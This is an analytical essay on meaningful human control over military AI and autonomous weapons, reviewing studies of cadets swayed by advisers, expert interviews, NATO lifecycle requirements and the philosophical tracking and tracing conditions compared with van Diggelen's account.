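Advisory software leaves every decision to a person, which seems to make it the safest of the three designs, but a study of US military cadets suggests that this person's moral judgement can be easy to sway. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 cadets work with an adviser for three months in simulated command-and-control exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

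The cadets then had to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million. Each cadet made a choice, received written advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

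After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human adviser (10 of 21). Twenty-eight of those 30 changed their answer again after the second advice, and 16 ended where they had started. Across the whole group, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one finished less protective.

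The advice added no new facts about the war and only gave more weight to one consideration, yet nearly half of the cadets changed their answers. Few said they were simply following the adviser, and most gave moral reasons of their own. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." If a questionnaire asked how much control they felt they had, such cadets might well report that they had decided for themselves.

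Some of the change in the cadets' answers may have come from answering the same question three times, since the study had no group that did so without advice. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, so the second may have succeeded partly because it came last. With groups of 41 and 21, the study could have missed a moderate difference between robot and human. And because the advice was written, the study provides little evidence about a robot that argues its case aloud.

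Even with these limits, the result complicates the values evaluation. If researchers ask people afterwards whether a decision matched their values, advice may already have shifted both the decision and the answer. Asking about values before the software gives any advice would provide a better standard. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisory systems present competing values at the same time. That seems right, because most of the cadets who changed their minds did so again as soon as they saw the other side.

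### Do experts look for the same things?

Designers also have to agree on which features of a system matter for control. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince explored this in two-hour interviews with 12 experts from the Netherlands and Australia. Four worked in human factors (the study of how people work with technology), four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military.

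The experts compared eight systems, among them an ordinary car, the Reaper, the slaughterbot and software that spreads propaganda. An interviewer presented three at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control and how the third differed. Each answer produced a distinction, such as continuous control versus "set and forget", on which the expert then rated all eight systems from 1 to 5.

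The interviews yielded 156 distinctions. The researchers grouped 111 of them into 17 shared distinctions, each mentioned at least twice. Autonomy came up most often, followed by destructiveness and the timing of control, but none of the 17 came from all 12 experts. Of the remaining 45, 26 each came from a single expert, and the researchers set aside 19 because their meaning was unclear.

The researchers measured the overlap between two experts by dividing the number of distinctions both had used by the number that at least one of them had used. The result is 0 if they share no distinctions and 1 if their lists are identical. If two experts each listed 13 distinctions, the average in the study, and shared four, they would have 22 different ones between them and an overlap of 4/22, or about 0.18. The average over all 66 pairs was 0.1755.

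Van Diggelen and colleagues know of no similar study that used this measure, so they have nothing to compare this seemingly low figure with. The figure also depends on how they grouped similar answers by hand. It doesn't measure disagreement directly, because an expert who never mentioned the timing of control might still consider it essential if someone else brought it up.

The ratings are more useful for showing how much the experts disagreed. When experts rated a system by the timing of control, the standard deviation was typically 0.7 points on the five-point scale. For moral sensitivity it was 1.4, although this distinction came up only four times. The pattern would matter a great deal if it held in a larger group, because designers cannot reserve moral decisions for people unless they agree on which decisions are moral. The experts also disagreed about the slaughterbot. Some condemned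 it because they thought its facial recognition was unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and a munition that homes in on radars.

The researchers turned the shared distinctions into a map of design choices. It shows, for example, that a covert mission limits radio contact, so the system needs more autonomy, which reduces the operator's situation awareness. A map like this can help a design team notice a consequence it might have overlooked. The team cannot use it to determine which choice is best, because it is based on 12 experts, only one of them from the military.

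### From the laboratory to a weapon in use

All of these studies are small or simulated, and none tested a weapon. The robot dogs were unarmed, the patients and the war were fictional, and the experts worked from photographs and short descriptions. Such studies are still good at finding faults. For example, if one soldier in eight loses track of a robot, the designers have a reason to change the display, even if they don't know the exact rate across a whole army.

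They are much worse at showing that faults are rare. Suppose all eight soldiers in a trial had kept track of their robots. Even if they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, because at that rate all eight would succeed about one time in 20 (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Researchers would need about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that failures occur less than 1% of the time.

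Even those 300 trials would cover only the conditions in which they took place. In combat, enemies deceive and soldiers are tired and afraid, so problems found in the laboratory probably carry over more reliably than successes. If health professionals had no time for explanations in a simulation, a gunner under fire is unlikely to have time for them either.

Testing therefore has to continue once a system is in use. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (2024), a chapter by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, including van Diggelen, connects four loops: governance, design, development and operation. Laws and policies constrain the design, the design guides development, and experience in operation can lead to changes in any of the other three. The loops run at different speeds, from years for a law to seconds for an operator's intervention.

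The paper's example is a military base in a city, where suicide bombers in ordinary-looking cars keep attacking the gate. The commander installs rapid-fire guns that shoot into a fixed zone when a guard gives the order. The guard may mistake a civilian for an attacker, and the guns may hit people from the base who are in the zone. Before the guns enter service, a legal review sets requirements for the guard's controls and for what happens if the system fails. Once the guns are in use, the armed forces monitor incidents and use them to improve the training, the design or the rules.

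Heijnen and colleagues identify two points where control can be lost. The first is during development, when developers may settle a moral question that the design left open. For instance, an engineer who selects training images of "hostile vehicles" influences which cars the system will treat as threats. The second is between development and use, when someone has to adjust the system to a particular mission. The researchers say that methods to support this step are lacking. They also accept that no method can guarantee responsible behaviour in every situation, which is their main reason for continuing the loops throughout the system's life.

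A NATO research group that included van Diggelen has tried to turn the same idea into requirements that a buyer could put in a contract. Boardman and McNeish describe the group's work in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (2024). The group follows a system from law and policy through design, testing, training and mission planning to the mission and the debriefing. Its draft requirements are based on six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do.

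One draft requirement is that a system provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project must set the bracketed value for itself. NATO released the group's final report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says the report identifies 17 possible methods and stresses that no universal solution exists. An earlier symposium summary from NATO STO, the alliance's science and technology organisation, called for robust ways to measure meaningful human control.

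To fill in the brackets for the guns at the gate, suppose a car travelling at 15 metres a second enters the zone 60 metres from the gate. The guard then has four seconds. If guards in realistic trials need six seconds to distinguish an attacker from a panicked driver, the system fails the requirement, even if the guards feel in control. A barrier further up the road, which would force cars to slow down before they reach the zone, might be an easier remedy than better software.

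## Tracking and tracing compared with van Diggelen's account

Requirements like the guard's six seconds can help a buyer check whether a person is able to control a weapon, but they do not explain why such control should make that person responsible for what the weapon does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, began with responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they wanted to prevent responsibility gaps, situations in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly be blamed. They argued that meaningful human control requires two conditions, tracking and tracing.

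### Where the conditions come from

Compatibilists think people can be responsible for their actions even when those actions have a complete causal explanation, as long as the decision comes about in the right way. Some other philosophers hold that people are responsible only if their decisions escape ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing. On the compatibilist view, handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically end human responsibility.

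Under John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential 1998 compatibilist theory, a person has "guidance control" over an action if the mechanism behind it, the process of deciding, meets two requirements. It must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would change what the person does in a wide enough range of circumstances. It must also be the person's own, which requires them to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally as a result.

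Someone with agoraphobia may recognise every reason to go out and help an injured stranger but still find it almost impossible to leave the house, because the mechanism behind their behaviour does not respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that is not their own. Someone who settles a matter by tossing a coin owns the outcome, because they chose to rely on chance.

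Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and its crew as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn responsiveness into tracking and ownership into tracing:

- Tracking: the system demonstrably and verifiably responds to the relevant human moral reasons, however many layers of software and hardware separate people from the effects.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately react to them morally because of its effects and their own role.

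The test for tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Roger Federer serve at match point, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won Wimbledon. Federer does win, but the fan was watching last year's final, which the broadcaster was showing because rain had stopped play. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but Nozick would not count it as knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

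In the military version, P is the statement that children are present at a target, and M is the method an officer uses to find out. M tracks the facts if:

1. were P false, M would not indicate that children are present;
2. were P true, M would indicate that they are.

Imagine that M is software that never recognises anyone shorter than 1.4 metres. It gives the right answer on each of a hundred missions with no children nearby. It still fails the second test, because it would have missed any children who had been there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect reliability, but someone has to decide how reliable the response must be.

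The system must track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the figures at the target were young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour should change to match.

By this test, the planner who never thought about funerals is not in control, even on a day without one. The planner was lucky, because the drone would have flown low over mourners too.

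Tracing extends a familiar idea about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With complex machines, responsibility may also trace back to other people. A pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let them do what they ought to, but must rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

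### What the accounts share

The preprint of van Diggelen's chapter does not cite the 2018 paper, but the 2021 study of patient triage that van Diggelen co-wrote summarises it, and van Diggelen and colleagues cite it in passing in their paper on the five control patterns. Neither the chapter nor the patterns paper compares the two accounts, so readers have to infer most of the agreements and conflicts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven helped write the introduction to the handbook in which the chapter appeared. There, they and their colleagues say that they do not aim to settle on one notion of control (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*).

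Both accounts hold that having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control. Van Diggelen gives the example of a driver who suddenly receives control on a motorway. The 2018 paper has a similar example, an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on.

Both accounts also allow people to exercise control in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Mark Roorda's proposal that commanders can control an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. They accept the principle but doubt that existing procedures are sufficient, because a commander may have an official duty to make the necessary judgments without being able to make them. These include how the weapon will behave on a particular battlefield, whether an enemy could hijack its software and whether staff could switch it off in time.

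They therefore include settings, training and institutions in the design, as van Diggelen does. For instance, a city could give automated cars separate lanes so that they never encounter cyclists. The barrier that slows cars before they reach the gate works the same way.

### May a machine respond to moral reasons?

Van Diggelen's definition bars machines from making moral decisions, while tracking requires a system to respond to moral reasons. For example, a survey drone might fly higher when it comes upon a funeral because its designers built it to respect mourners. If the officer in charge would want this, the drone's response is evidence of tracking. Under van Diggelen's definition it is a problem, because the drone resolved a conflict between privacy and thorough inspection that no person had decided.

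The naval mine with a rigid matching rule is the opposite case. It makes no moral decision, but it fails to track its users' reasons, because it would also explode under a ship full of survivors.

Still, the "system" that has to track reasons includes its human operators. A drone that detects a crowd and asks the officer what to do could satisfy both. The two accounts conflict only over machines that respond to moral reasons without asking a human.

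Even there, the two accounts led to the same practical conclusion about the robots of 2018. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that those robots could not distinguish, for example, civilians from civilians who had joined the fighting, so a robot that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. Better robots could change that judgement, but van Diggelen's prohibition would apply however good they became.

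### Who has to understand the weapon?

Tracing requires only one suitable person, who could be a designer far from the battlefield. This matters for slaughterbots, whose behavior their operators cannot predict. In a footnote, van Diggelen and colleagues reject the reply that operators could trust the manufacturer and a certification agency to have built the weapon in a morally correct way. They argue that the operator did not make the moral decision, and neither did the manufacturer or certifier, who were too far from the event and did not know its context.

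Van Diggelen accepts prior control by planners who are also far away, so the objection must rest on the certifier's ignorance of the context rather than on distance alone. This is convincing for a weapon that pursues individuals through a city, because no certifier can foresee who will be standing next to them. The objection is weaker if the weapon works only in a narrow, predictable setting, where a certifier may know nearly everything that matters.

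On the other hand, one person's understanding doesn't seem to be enough. An engineer who knows exactly how a weapon fails, and accepts responsibility for it, may have no power to stop anyone from launching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, but the wording of their condition includes only understanding.

In their example of divided knowledge, programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody both understands the technology and is aware of being responsible, so tracing fails and there is a responsibility gap.

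Control would also be lacking on van Diggelen's account, because the commanders lack system understanding. But the two accounts allow different remedies. If a programmer came to accept responsibility, tracing would be satisfied even though the commanders still overrated the weapon. The problem might then show up as a failure of tracking, if the weapon did not do what the commanders had reason to want. Van Diggelen's approach leads more directly to the practical remedy of training the commanders or taking the weapon away from them.

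Tracing sets a stricter requirement for people's sense of responsibility than van Diggelen's account does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system may be out of control if commanders do not see its actions as their own. Participants in the triage study felt a lack of control, which van Diggelen treats as a poor score on one measure, experienced control, but which could mean to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that control was missing.

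### The Goalkeeper gun

Both accounts discuss the Goalkeeper anti-missile gun but use it to make opposite points. Van Diggelen and colleagues treat it as a model of restricted autonomy. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open waters against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a British Goalkeeper in the Falklands war misidentified an Argentine Exocet as friendly because the missile was a French type, and they present this as a failure of tracking. They cite no source, and the story is doubtful because the Royal Navy appears to have adopted Goalkeeper only after the 1982 war.

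The story is still useful as a thought experiment. A gun that recognises missile types does not track whether a missile is hostile, since it would react the same way whoever fired it. By van Diggelen's standard, the people who set the rule would have lacked anticipatory awareness, because they did not foresee an enemy with French missiles. Control would therefore have failed under both accounts.

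The restrictions in the chapter would not have prevented this, because an Exocet crossing open water at high speed is the kind of target they allow. The gun's moral operational design domain would also have to specify which missiles the enemy owns. Nozick's test is a good way to find such omissions. Designers can take each fact on which a decision depends, suppose it were false and check whether the system would detect the difference.

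### Whose reasons count?

A commander might use an autonomous weapon in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage, knowing that the weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and its actions trace back to someone who understands it. Van Diggelen's definition also seems to count this war crime as being under meaningful human control, because a person made the decision with enough information and the weapon carried it out.

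The verdict on tracking depends on treating the commander's reasons as the relevant ones. The 2018 paper requires only that the reasons be human, and they may come from designers, programmers or lawmakers. If the lawmakers' reasons were the relevant ones, the weapon would fail the tracking condition.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed sorting reasons by their distance from an action (described in Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*). Proximal reasons are close to the action, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and more remote, such as the plan to get home safely or a social norm. A self-driving car could respond correctly to every pedestrian and still drive in a hurry when its owner wanted a safe trip.

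In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) uses the same scale to place drivers, designers, regulators and society around an automated vehicle. He criticises a framework for autonomous weapons that considers only the operator, because governments and others also influence what a weapon does. This supports van Diggelen's decision to study the whole chain of command.

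The scale helps sort reasons but does not determine which should prevail. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system should track normative reasons, which actually count for or against an action, rather than motivating reasons, which only move someone to act. For example, the commander's desire for an advantage is a motivating reason for the unlawful attack but does not justify it.

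Veluwenkamp's proposal creates a new problem because some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that normative reasons are the same for everyone. If everyone has the same reason to spare civilians, a weapon that responds to it is not responding to any particular person's reasons, so tracking cannot help to identify who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues answer that reasons attach to people through their roles. Their example is an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom the leader has a duty to supervise. Baum and colleagues want the leader to set out such commitments in advance, along with the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority and when it must ask for help. The leader then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.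 This is close to van Diggelen's prior control, but adds a regular review.

The role-based answer oddly implies that the commander lacks meaningful control over the unlawful attack they planned and carried out. A commander's role includes obeying the laws of war, so a weapon that helps to break those laws does not track the commander's role-based reasons. Baum and colleagues can reply that people must answer for an AI system whenever they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, whether or not they were at fault. But responsibility would then no longer depend on successful tracking.

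It seems better to use actual and normative reasons for different purposes. Investigators assigning blame should ask whose actual reasons the weapon served. Designers should aim for weapons that track normative reasons, because building a weapon that does whatever its user wants is not an achievement.

### From conditions to designs

Tracking and tracing say what must be true of a system, with two general guidelines for design. Van Diggelen offers patterns, a design cycle and three measures. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, link the two approaches. Van den Hoven is one of the co-authors, and van Diggelen's chapter cites their paper for the moral operational design domain and for the rule that machines must not make moral decisions. They derive four properties from tracking and tracing:

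1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within it.
2. People and AI have compatible representations of the task, the setting and each other's limits.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The property about ability and authority can be written as a rule:

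ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The guard at the gate has the authority to fire and bears responsibility for the result. But a guard who has too little time to identify an attacker lacks the ability, so the design fails. The rule also covers the engineer who understands a weapon but cannot stop its launch, and so has too little authority to bear the responsibility.

The explicit links require that people know their responsibility when they make a decision, and that investigators can trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. The links would help when the analyst, planner and commander blame one another, because a record would show what each decided.

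Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and the researchers do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. They also recommend team design patterns for describing how people and AI work together.

Tracking could in turn improve van Diggelen's measures. The values evaluation measures whether people approve of what the team did, but not what the team would have done in other circumstances. Evaluators could test this with pairs of scenarios. Suppose they fly a drone through 40 simulated villages, once with a funeral procession and once without. If the drone climbs in 38 of the runs with a procession and two of those without, it is probably responding to processions. If it climbs in 38 of the runs with a procession and 35 of those without, it spares nearly all the mourners but is mostly responding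 to something else.

### Agency instead of control

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, proposes studying human agency, the ability to make choices and act. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that "control" suggests one-way command by individuals, whereas people and AI increasingly share the work of thinking. Agency is then distributed between them, and how they work together may leave more room for one or the other. At UN talks in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) described agency as an under-recognised aspect of human judgment and control. AutoPractices' *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit on human agency for policymakers, developers and users.

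Bode's argument challenges van Diggelen's definition, which assumes that analysts can separate human decisions from machine ones. The military cadets changed their moral choices after receiving advice, which suggests that this separation can be difficult. Bode also criticises giving people and machines the tasks each does best, because this division creates new weaknesses, such as lapses of attention. Van Diggelen's patterns partly address this criticism by including monitoring and handover. But describing how agency is distributed does not settle how much of it people need to keep. A commander or a treaty still needs a standard for that, such as van Diggelen's or tracking and tracing.

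### Rivals or complements?

The two accounts can usually work together, with tracking and tracing used to test what van Diggelen's methods produce. They conflict over machines that respond well to moral reasons without a person's decision. Suppose thousands of paired tests showed that a drone was better than tired operators at recognising funerals and climbing away. Tracking would favour letting the drone do this without an operator's decision, which van Diggelen's definition would forbid.

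An officer could remove much of this conflict by studying the results and ordering the drone to climb whenever it detects a procession. The officer would then have made the moral decision in advance, with good evidence of how the drone would carry it out. This works because the instruction is simple and a needless climb does little harm. An order to attack anyone who seems hostile leaves far more to the machine, and a mistake may kill someone, so van Diggelen's prohibition is the safer rule for that kind of order.
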